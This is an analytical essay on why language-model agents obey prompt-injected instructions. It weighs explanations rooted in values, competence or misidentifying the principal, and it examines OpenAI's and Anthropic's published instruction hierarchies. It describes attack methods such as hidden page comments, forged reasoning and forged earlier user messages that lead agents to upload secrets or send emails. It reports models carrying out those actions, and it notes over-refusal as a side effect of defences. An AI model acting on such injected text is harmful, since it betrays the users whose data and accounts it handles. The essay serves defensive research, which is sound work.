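# Whether obeying injected instructions is a failure of values, of competence or of knowing one's principal

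## What an injected instruction is and three explanations of why models obey it

An injected instruction is a command that an outsider places in material a language model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, hoping the model will obey it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It does the most damage when the target is an agent, a language model that can also run programs, open pages and send messages. Models sometimes carry out these commands, and researchers disagree about why. The answer affects how developers should train the next model.

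In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave an agent a command line and a file of secrets, and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained text posing as a request from the user to send the file to an outside server. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model with published weights, uploaded the file in 26% of attempts, while the other models did so in at most 2%. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning, every model sent the file more than half the time.

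Commercial products have failed in the same way. In August 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit discussion and clicked the button to summarize it. One comment contained hidden instructions, and the assistant followed them, opening the user's account page and then the user's email. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), a report by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes four techniques that each sent the user's emails to an attacker's server after the user had asked only for a summary.

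### What the model receives

A person using a chat program sees separate turns, but the model receives one long string of text containing the product's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and any page it has fetched. The model works only from this string and its trained weights. Software inserts markers called role tags into the string to label each part by its source.

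The system tag marks general rules from the company that trained the model or, in many products, from the business that built the product around it. The user tag marks requests from the person using the model. The tool tag marks output from programs the model calls, which for an agent includes every web page it opens. Reasoning models also have a tag for their private reasoning, which they use when writing the answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one format. Reserved tokens (tokens are the units of text a model reads) mark where each message starts and stops, a keyword identifies its author, and a "channel" label separates reasoning from tool calls and from the final answer.

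Outsiders normally cannot write these tags. Ye and colleagues explain that if a user of Claude, Anthropic's model, types one into the chat window, the software turns it into ordinary characters. Anyone can copy a tone or layout, or claim to be the user, so the tag is the only clue to a text's origin that an attacker cannot easily forge.

In practice the labelling is less tidy than this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Many developers paste a task and a document into a single message. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) warned against this because it leaves no tag between the two. Brave, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, concluded that the Comet browser passed page text to the model without distinguishing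 it from the user's request. In a case like that, the software has failed before the model does anything. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that developers train models to give system and user text more weight than tool output, so text mistakenly placed under a trusted tag gets that extra weight. An explanation of why *models* obey injected instructions should therefore start with cases where the tags were right.

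### Whose instructions count

A principal is a party whose instructions the model should act on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. The author of a web page is not one of them. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on what its principals want. Claude should still consider the interests of people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest with the other side without taking orders from them.

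Principals can disagree with each other, so developers add an instruction hierarchy, the rule that instructions from more trusted sources override conflicting ones from less trusted sources. In the version that Wallace and colleagues proposed, the system message outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, since the dealer has no reason to mind, but it should not agree to sell a car for one dollar. Wallace and colleagues decided against having the model ignore every instruction in lower-ranked text. That would prevent injection, but it would also ruin the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions.

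### From a translation trick to hierarchy training

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, would follow an order contained in the sentence, even when his prompt warned that the text might contain a trick. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared this to SQL injection, an attack on databases that works when software inserts untrusted input directly into a trusted command. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took its instruction and its input as separate fields, and that attacks through the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought a fix was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

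Most early attackers typed their instructions into the model themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the conversation and can instead plant text where an application will fetch it. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when the user could not see them. Agents today face this form of the attack, often called indirect prompt injection.

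From 2024 onwards, developers responded by training the hierarchy into the model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that it became much more resistant to attacks, but conceded that powerful attacks would probably still succeed. Willison (2024) replied within days that "improved" was not good enough, since an attacker who fails more often will try harder.

### Injection, jailbreaks and how researchers count successes

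In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. With an injected instruction, the user is usually the victim, having asked for something innocent. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) gives this as the reason indirect attacks can do much more damage than direct ones. Willison (2024) has complained that people keep using one word for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Wallace and colleagues, among others, blur the distinction by speaking of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the instructions of the business running the product.

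This affects how to read the experiments, because many of them put the attack in the user's turn, and a user is a principal. A model that obeys a user against the system message has ranked two principals wrongly, and a model that gives a user dangerous information has failed to refuse. Neither has obeyed instructions from a stranger's web page. User-turn tests can still help show whether a model goes by its tags. Ye and colleagues put forged reasoning into user messages along with 313 harmful requests to test whether the model would take a user's text for its own thoughts. That is evidence about whether a model misreads the source of a text, but much weaker evidence about what the same model would do with a command in an email.

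The standard measure in this work is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even low rates matter because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a success rate of *p* per attempt would have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts. That chance would exceed 50% after eight attempts at a rate of 8.5%, and after 139 at 0.5%. Studies also define success differently. Ye and colleagues counted an uploaded file as a success, whereas most scenarios in the competition also required that the model's final answer give the user no hint of what had happened.

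Real attackers revise an attack in response to the defence until it works, rather than repeating themselves 139 times. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, as opposed to one from a fixed list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) takes its title from the fact that the attacker acts after the defender. Ye and colleagues cite results in which skilled people succeeded close to 100% of the time against late-2025 models that had scored almost perfectly on fixed lists. A model may score well on a fixed list only because it has learned that list.

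### Three explanations

Suppose the agent uploads the file. The common diagnosis, reported in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), is that models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data or for enforcing a priority among sources. This combines two faults and leaves out a third case, in which a model can do both but obeys the injected instruction anyway. OpenAI classes obedience to instructions hidden in a website as "misaligned goals", along with misunderstanding the task, and treats "execution errors" as a separate category.

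On the **values explanation**, training gave the model a drive to comply that isn't tied to its principals' interests. The model can correctly tell whether a request came from the page or the user. It uploads the file anyway, because training rewarded doing what a piece of text asks and did little to make its compliance depend on whom the act would serve. The model is like an employee who will do anything anyone asks, and so copies the payroll for someone he knows is a stranger. "Values" here means what the model's behaviour aims at, so the explanation doesn't depend on whether models have feelings.

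According to the **competence explanation**, the model's aims are fine, but it either fails to track which text is command and which is data, or tracks this correctly and then fails to carry out what it has decided. An employee with a task list from her manager and a pile of letters to summarise could make a similar mistake if she mixed up a line from a letter with her tasks and acted on it. She knows who her manager is and, if asked, would say that a letter can't set her tasks. An agent that has read a lot of web text since its user's last message is in much the same position.

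On the **principal explanation**, the model wants to serve the right people and handles its inputs competently, but it has a false or uncertain belief about whose instructions carry authority. It is like an employee who transfers money because a caller sounds like the boss. Ye and colleagues similarly note that a manager's request for a transfer is routine, while a stranger's may be a catastrophe even if the words are identical. The agent might believe that its user wrote the instruction in the page. Or it might know that the instruction came from the page but suppose that the user wanted it to follow the page's directions. The second belief is understandable, since people do ask agents to open a document and carry out the steps in it.

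The competence and principal explanations overlap. Ye and colleagues favour role confusion, in which the model internally represents text as coming from a source other than the one given in its tag. Such a model has both lost track of a label and acquired a false belief about who is speaking. One way to distinguish the two explanations is by what causes the error. If any long or distracting input causes it, the failure is better described as one of competence. If the error depends on evidence about the speaker, such as a familiar manner or a claimed name, the model looks more like the employee on the telephone.

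A model's behavior often doesn't show which explanation applies. Ye and colleagues point out that when researchers move an instruction from one role to another and the output stays the same, the model may have misread the role, or it may have read it correctly and ignored the hierarchy. The explanations are also compatible, since one model can have all three faults or different attacks can exploit different ones.

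Still, a developer has to decide what to fix. If the values explanation is right, clearer tags will achieve little, since the model already reads them, and training has to reward it for checking whether an action serves its principals. If the problem is competence, the fix is to mark sources more strongly, change how the model takes in text, or keep secrets away from a model that is easily distracted. If the model has false beliefs about authority, it needs better information about who is speaking and what that party may ask for, and practice on doubtful cases.

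Choosing the wrong explanation wastes effort and can also make the model less useful. If a developer treats every failure as a lack of suspicion and trains the model to refuse uploads, it will also refuse when its real user wants a file uploaded. Ye and colleagues expect this problem with any defence that recognises attacks by their content. Wallace and colleagues saw a mild version in their own trained models, which sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

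## Conceptual arguments for each explanation and what each predicts

Suppose an agent sends its user's secrets to a stranger because it mistook the stranger's command for the user's. Whether the agent is misaligned or has made a mistake depends on what alignment means. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) gave a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Because this definition concerns the assistant's motives, he wrote that better knowledge or ability would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

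Christiano meant the definition *de dicto*, a term philosophers use when what matters is the description someone has in mind rather than the thing that fits it. In his example, an assistant thinks H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though buying apples isn't what H wants.

The assistant in the shop knows who H is but is wrong about H's tastes, whereas the agent is wrong about who H is. Excusing the agent in the same way therefore requires reading "operator" de dicto too, so that the agent's aim is "do what my operator wants, whoever that is". An agent with that aim that obeys a stranger and sends the file has made a factual mistake. An agent whose aim is "do what this text asks" would also send the file, but without getting any fact wrong, and it was already misaligned when only its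 user was talking to it.

Christiano also warned that researchers can't simply infer a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but people don't generally try to maximise their number of descendants. For the values explanation, this means that even proof that training rewarded compliance would not show that the model has compliance as a goal.

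### Where a drive to comply might come from

The simplest explanation is that developers rewarded models for obeying anything that looked like an instruction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would class this as goal misspecification, meaning a training objective that fails to capture what its designers wanted. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, an online essay, describes instruction-following as the main alignment target in practice. Developers hope the system will be safe because it does what they say. The essay's author thinks this may be the best realistic option for early advanced systems, partly because people could order such a system to stop. But emphasizing instruction-following in training would also make the system more likely to follow every instruction, "including those from unauthorized users", and the author has no good solution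 for telling principals from skilled impostors.

Indiscriminate reward could explain why GPT-3 in 2022 dropped a translation to follow an order in the sentence it was translating, but it fits recent models badly. If training had rewarded obeying any command anywhere, plain injected instructions should succeed most of the time, yet all but one of the models that Ye and colleagues tested obeyed them in at most 2% of attempts. Ordinary training also discourages such obedience, since a model that has to summarise a letter gets no reward for following instructions in the letter.

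More plausibly, the reward was right but the model still learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a game-playing agent by rewarding it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and it seems to be easier to learn.

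Something similar may have happened to language models. In training, nearly every instruction came from someone entitled to give it, so a model that obeyed all instructions received the same reward as one that obeyed only its principals. Langosco and colleagues expect a model to learn a substitute goal when the substitute is simpler than the intended goal or is rewarded more often. Obeying all instructions is simpler because it doesn't require checking where they came from.

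*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an even closer parallel. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent had learned to follow the bot, which works well as long as the bot is an expert. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though the agent could observe its own reward falling.

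Shah and colleagues say a model has misgeneralised its goal only if it is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation and its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They don't require the model to have an inner desire. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would quickly get it to do the task. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they counted that as a failure of capability.

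If a short prompt or a small amount of training makes a model ignore commands in web pages, the model could already tell sources apart, so its earlier obedience was not a failure of competence. This result can't establish that the model had bad values, though, because the prompt may have supplied a rule the model hadn't learned.

Misgeneralisation also predicts that training will help when it includes situations that distinguish the true goal from the substitute. In the coin game, goals generalised much better once Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels. The levels already varied in every respect except the coin's position, and that variety hadn't helped. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, moving the cheese only slightly didn't help much. The agent kept using the corner as its guide until the researchers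 scattered the cheese over quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, since these tend to be the ones that distinguish the two goals. For injection, more requests from users would teach the model nothing about strangers, so training would need examples in which a stranger gives the command and obeying hurts the user.

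In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not separated colour from shape. A language model's training may likewise fail to separate being tagged as user text from sounding like a user. The model could then learn the right goal, serving its user, but a bad way of identifying the user. So an ambiguity in the training data can produce either a wrong goal or a wrong belief about who is speaking, and finding the ambiguity doesn't show which one it produced.

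*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish these explanations. An agent that plans with a better model of the world will make fewer mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more effectively. Each general improvement in capability therefore makes an agent that deliberately obeys strangers more useful to them.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that training on human preferences gives models separate dispositions to be helpful, honest and harmless, but no ability to decide between them when they conflict. The model therefore acts on whichever disposition the wording of its input triggers most strongly. A person under pressure can stop and ask which duty matters more in the situation. Millière thinks that to do the same, a model would have to detect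 the conflict, weigh each norm in context, resolve the conflict on principle and act on the result.

Millière responds to the objection that models merely misunderstand the situation and fall for stories no adult would believe. He argues that many successful attacks use plausible stories, and that models can recognise an implausible story when asked about it. Models can therefore have the relevant knowledge without acting on it. He also found that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could note a safety concern in its written reasoning and then produce the harmful text anyway. These are a handful of examples from one early reasoning model, but they show that a model can act against its own reasoning.

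This argument applies less to injected instructions than its vocabulary suggests, because Millière uses "prompt injection" mostly for jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is a principal, and helping the user conflicts with avoiding harm. The model owes no help to whoever wrote a web page. If it is disposed to help only its principals, a command in a page creates no such conflict. If it is disposed to help anyone, the conflict is real, but then that disposition explains why the model obeys, and the missing deliberation explains only why nothing stops it. Millière's fourth requirement, acting on the conclusion one has reached, belongs under competence in any case.

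His argument makes the distinct prediction that, if training only adds reactions to familiar prompts, defences will hold against attacks like those in the training set and fail against new ones. He finds OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" a promising remedy. It trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The o1 model, trained this way, blocked more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer legitimate ones, though the most effective jailbreaks in one benchmark still succeeded against it 28% of the time.

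### Why competence might fail for deep reasons

David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sets out the competence explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that inside a language model there is no "data" or "instruction", only a next token to predict. The cure for SQL injection worked because a database engine handles data and instructions differently, whereas every defence for language models, he argues, tries to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a security flaw in which a program with special privileges acts on behalf of someone who has none.

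David C is right that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from obeying a line in an email, so the architecture can't guarantee immunity. But it doesn't follow that this is why a given model obeyed. Next-token predictors learn many distinctions that nobody built in, such as the one between French and English, and the low rates of obeying plain injected commands suggest that they also learn something about the difference between a principal's instructions and a line in an email. A deputy can also be confused about who is asking while knowing that it has received a request. David C's practical advice is sound either way: a model that reads text from some party should have only the privileges that party should have.

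Millière's earlier paper, *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), ties the weakness to in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples or directions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a model shown two English sentences with French translations and then a third English sentence infers that it should translate the third. Some research suggests that this resembles temporary training while the model reads. If so, hostile text can partly retrain the model. Millière points out that ordinary fine-tuning on as few as 100 hostile examples had almost completely undone a model's safety training.

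This favours the competence explanation. A model that infers its task from everything in front of it can obey an injected instruction without wanting to please whoever wrote it, because it treats the instruction as part of the evidence about what the task is. This way of inferring tasks would also explain why developers can't simply remove the weakness, since the same ability lets models follow new directions from users. Millière expects longer inputs to worsen the problem by giving an attacker more room.

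The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, however. The comparison with training comes mostly from small artificial models. Most injected instructions are single commands with no examples, and Millière offers only a hypothesis about how such a command could have the same effect.

### Two ways to be wrong about a principal

A model can be wrong about authority because it doesn't know the rule, or because it knows the rule but doesn't recognise who is speaking. A new receptionist would make the first mistake by thinking any visitor may sign for parcels, and the second by knowing that only staff may sign but handing a parcel to a man in a stolen uniform. Developers publish rules about authority for their models, but a model may have learned them badly, and the rules may not cover the situation it faces.

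*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges whether a flow of information is appropriate by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information and the terms on which it may be shared. An attacker can falsify the sender, so that a request seems to come from the user, or falsify the terms by claiming that somebody has already approved the action. An agent that accepts such a claim from an outsider is mistaken about the rule, because a stranger's email can't grant permission on the user's behalf.

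Their experiments contain signs of both mistakes. In one, an email assistant read messages that invited a reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B still replied 54.0% of the time if the email claimed prior authorisation and 49.8% if it didn't. When the user had asked for replies, it sent them more than 97% of the time. The user's request affected its behaviour much more than the sender's claim of authority did, which suggests that the model tracks the limits of its permission only roughly. SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist injected instructions, did worse, replying in 88.2% and 85.1% of the summary-only cases. These results call for some caution because the replies were mostly harmless acknowledgements, and some of the emails without a claim of authority still said that an automatic reply would be fine.

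Failure to recognise the speaker shows up more clearly in their adaptive attack. An attacking model rewrote emails until Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message that its user hadn't authorised. The rewriting raised the success rate from 0.67% to 96.7%, most often by adding a forged earlier message from the user to the email thread. Claude had flagged one of the original emails as an injection, but after the rewrite it said the user had "explicitly stated" the forged permission. Emails that used persuasion without forged consent rarely worked on it. A model with a general drive to comply shouldn't need forged permission, so the result counts against the values explanation for this model.

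Failing to recognise the speaker can also be a failure of competence, so the two explanations overlap and the cause of the error decides which applies. The error counts as not knowing one's principal if misleading cues about the speaker caused it, and as a failure of competence if length or distraction did. Role confusion is therefore a case of not knowing one's principal, because imitation of a style causes it.

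Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe two situations that look identical to the agent after every check it can make. In one, the user approved the transfer, and in the other, an attacker forged the approval. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must make the transfer with the same probability *q* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The proof doesn't show that such pairs exist in every product, since a signature check or a question to the user can tell them apart. Where they do exist, an agent with good values, full competence and the right rule will still sometimes fail.

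### A worked model of the decision

A simple formula helps to show which observations would separate the explanations. The numbers are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real model. Say that the agent obeys a command if

*w*[*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*] + (1 − *w*)*C* > 0

Here *p* is the probability the agent assigns to the command being authorised, *B* is the benefit to the agent's principals if it is authorised, and *H* is the harm if it isn't. *C* is how strongly the agent is drawn to complying for its own sake, and *w* is the weight it gives to its principals' interests. With *B* = 1 and *C* = 1, we can compare a harmful command (*H* = 20) with a mild one (*H* = 0.5).

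| Agent | *p* | *w* | Score at *H* = 20 | Score at *H* = 0.5 | Obeys while *H* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.02 | 1 | −19.58, refuses | −0.47, refuses | 0.02 |
| Mistaken about the principal | 0.97 | 1 | 0.37, obeys | 0.96, obeys | 32 |
| Driven to comply | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18, obeys | 0.94, obeys | 25 |
| Unable to track the source | 0.6 | 1 | −7.40, refuses | 0.40, obeys | 1.5 |

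The agent that can't track the source has a credence of 0.6 whatever channel the command comes through. It cares about its principals, so it refuses anything dangerous, but it will do small favours for anyone. The formula leaves out another kind of incompetence, in which an agent reaches the right score and then does the wrong thing. Such slips would occur at about the same rate however harmful the command is.

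The mistaken agent and the compliance-driven agent behave almost alike here. Both obey the harmful command, and both stop only when the harm gets somewhat larger. On these numbers, raising the stakes barely separates bad values from a false belief, even though it is the obvious way to test an agent's values. Correcting the belief does separate them. If the mistaken agent learns that the command came from a web page, its credence drops to 0.02, its score drops to −19.58 and it refuses. The compliance-driven agent already knew where the command came from, so telling it doesn't stop it from obeying.

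Only the balance between the two terms affects the agent's choices, so a weight of *w* = 0.04 does not necessarily mean that the agent hardly cares about its principals. An agent with *w* = 0.5 and a pull of *C* = 24 would make exactly the same choices.

Christiano held that an aligned assistant should also decide sensibly when to ask, based on how important the decision is, how confident it is, and how much the question would annoy the user. Suppose that asking the user lowers the payoff by 0.1 and always gets a true answer. Asking is then worth *pB* − 0.1, which is 0.87 for the mistaken agent, compared with 0.37 for obeying, so it should ask even at 97% confidence. At *H* = 20, an agent that puts its principals first should skip the question only if its credence is above 0.995. So if an agent could easily have asked but sends the secrets without asking, it either has a very firm false belief,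 judges badly when to interrupt, or gives its principals too little weight.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) analyses a robot that can follow a human's orders or act on its own estimate of what the human wants. A robot with a perfect model of the human can always do better than blind obedience. Since real models are imperfect, the paper advises designers to err on the side of obedience for now. In that setting, every order comes from the human the robot serves. If strangers can insert orders into the same channel, a bias towards obedience helps them too.

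### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what to expect if a single explanation accounts for a model's failures.

| Test | Values: a drive to comply | Competence: loses track, or slips | Principal: doesn't know the rule | Principal: doesn't recognise the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does obedience fall as visible harm rises? | Slowly, if the drive is strong | Steeply if it loses track; not at all if it slips | Slowly | Slowly, until even a small doubt is too risky |
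| Does it change with the tag? | Hardly | Hardly, unless the marking becomes more conspicuous | Hardly, until someone explains what the tag implies | Only if the tag outweighs the style |
| Does it change with the style or claimed identity? | Hardly, if the command is clear | Less than with length, position or distraction | Mainly with claims of permission | Strongly |
| Can the model name the source when asked? | Yes | Often not, if it loses track; yes, if it slips | Yes, and it sees nothing wrong in obeying | No, it names the user |
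| Does training carry over to new attacks? | Widely if the goal misgeneralised; poorly if dispositions are shallow | To new wordings, less to longer inputs | Widely, once it has learned the rule | Poorly, to new disguises |

In the last row, two versions of the values explanation make opposite predictions. Goal misgeneralisation predicts that a few well-chosen examples will do much to correct the behaviour, while Millière's account of shallow dispositions predicts that they won't. The claim that models "want to comply" fits either result, so it predicts nothing here unless it also specifies where that drive came from.

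Asking the model to name the source of an instruction gives results that are easy to misread. The question draws attention to the source, so a model may answer correctly even if it had the source wrong when it acted. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence than a right one. What the model writes as it acts is better evidence than its later answers. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the internal activity of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to make it more or less trusting, then asked it about bank records that contained a payment request in the name of Emma Johnson, as though she were the user. In one run where it paid, the model described the text as a message from Emma that wanted a transfer made before the original task. It could tell the request from its task but believed that the request came from Emma. When made less trusting, it remarked that the text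 looked like instructions and went back to the user's question.

Another simple test is to tell the model the rule. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants an email thread with two requests from a colleague, only one of which the user had authorised. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's fell from 65% to 12%. The experiment had no attacker, and a model that obeys everything would presumably obey the added sentence too. Still, if one sentence removes a failure, the model was able to tell the two requests apart and may just not have known that it should.

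### When more than one explanation is true

A real model is quite likely to be a little too eager, a little confused and a little credulous at once. The formula allows for such mixtures, even though the explanations are sorted separately. An agent with *w* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, for example, obeys commands with a harm of up to 4. With only its weight off, and *p* at the sound agent's 0.02, it would stop at about 1. With only its credence off, it would stop at 1.5. The two faults together therefore let through attacks with harms above 1.5 and up to 4, which neither fault would let through alone.

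The agent obeys a command with a harm of 3 because of both its values and its belief, and correcting either would make it refuse. It is therefore more useful for a developer to ask which change would have stopped the attack, with everything else held fixed, than to ask whether values or belief caused it. The answer may differ from one attack to the next. Clearer evidence about the sender might stop the agent from obeying a message forged to look like the user's, but not a plain command that the model already knows came from a web page.

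## Written rules and formal definitions of whose instructions count

An agent that obeys an instruction in an email has failed only if it should have ignored that instruction. Sometimes it should obey, because the user has asked it to do whatever the email requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules on which instructions an agent should follow, and researchers have proposed formal definitions. These standards match on clear attacks but differ on some everyday cases, so a model can lose marks on a test based on one standard for doing what another requires.

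### OpenAI's chain of command

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. Guidelines, the lowest level, are defaults that the model can drop when the context suggests it. A further category, "No Authority", covers tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anyone's message.

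To decide what to do, the model first collects candidate instructions, which are everything in the Spec and any unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It then discards a candidate if it conflicts with a higher-level instruction, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. A command in a web page becomes a candidate only if an instruction with authority delegates authority to the page.

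Having no authority is different from having the lowest rank. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the order of authority in the 2024 first edition as platform, developer, user, tool, although OpenAI already wanted models to treat instructions in tool output as information by default. If tool output ranked last, a model could still follow a web page's request for a friendly greeting because the request conflicts with no other instruction. When tool output has no authority, the model should follow the page only if someone entitled to give it instructions has asked it to.

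OpenAI also covers text whose source is unclear. In one example, a user pastes in an article without quotation marks and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's mailbox and send the results to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary, point out the instruction and not act on it unless the user asks again. Taken literally, the procedure would give the instruction the user's authority, because it is unquoted text in a user message. The model has to set this result aside because the instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want.

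OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec and, on 29 October 2026, reorganised it under five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value now covers the chain of command, along with new guidance on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with an earlier one and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". He also noted a new instruction that the model shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating.

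OpenAI's list of risks used to class injection under "misaligned goals". According to Mowshowitz, the new list consists of third-party manipulation, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. He would have kept misaligned goals and execution errors as separate entries. That is a reasonable objection if the list is used for diagnosis, because "third-party manipulation" describes what the attacker did but not why the model complied.

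### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then to users, but this isn't a strict hierarchy. An operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses some trust, and users keep certain protections that no operator can remove. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt is acting as an operator.

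Anthropic calls documents, search results and tool output conversational inputs. Claude should treat instructions in them as information and judge how reliable each input is. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool and doubt a low-quality website. But even a reliable input has no authority over what Claude does. An error message can be right about what is wrong with a program without giving Claude permission to delete the program.

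Claude should also be more suspicious of instructions that would loosen its limits than of instructions that would tighten them. If a user's message contains text attributed to the operator without proof, Claude should normally give that text no more trust than it gives the user. It can be less wary if the text would only make it more cautious, since it would usually accept such a request from the user.

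*When Context Gets Root* calls Anthropic's hierarchy "explicitly non-strict", and Mowshowitz draws a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. Both companies nevertheless treat a plain injected instruction as only information if no principal asked the model to follow the page it appears on. The difference matters more when explaining a failure. If an OpenAI model obeys the page, an examiner can point to the step that went wrong, because the command should never have become a candidate instruction. With Claude, the examiner often has to show that it judged the context badly. This makes OpenAI's rules easier to test against, although they too rely on judgement when the label conflicts with what the user evidently wants, as in the case of the pasted article.

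### The same email as data and as a directive

Both companies write as though a reader could identify instructions from the text alone. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, argue that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data. They define a context as a sequence of messages, each with a privilege level, in the order system, user, conversation history, tool. Each message has an instruction part, which is the behaviour it calls for, and a data part, which is content the model processes without acting on it. The instruction part can direct the model to do something or constrain what it may do. Either part can change when other messages in the context change.

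In their example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details with anyone outside a company called ACME. The user then makes a request about new emails, and the inbox contains a message from someone at an outside address asking when the next model will be released.

If the user asked for a summary, the email has no instruction part. The only instructions are the company's ban and the user's request, which don't conflict, so the model can report that somebody asked about the release date. If the user asked the model to respond to new emails, the same email contains an implied instruction to reply with the date. That instruction conflicts with the ban in the system prompt, which outranks tool output, so the model should ignore it and respond without giving the date.

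Kariyappa and Suh express the general rule as a set. If *I*(*C*) contains every instruction part in the context, the active instructions are

*A*(*C*) = { *i* in *I*(*C*) : no *j* in *I*(*C*) both outranks *i* and conflicts with *i* }

Removing the ban from the example makes the email's directive active, and the model should tell the outsider the date. That seems right if the user wants people's questions answered. Suppose the email also asks for the user's contact list, which no message forbids sharing. Kariyappa and Suh handle this by counting an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what higher-ranked principals authorised. The result then depends on how much a request to respond to emails authorises, which the formula doesn't specify, so two people who disagree about that could both apply the definition correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

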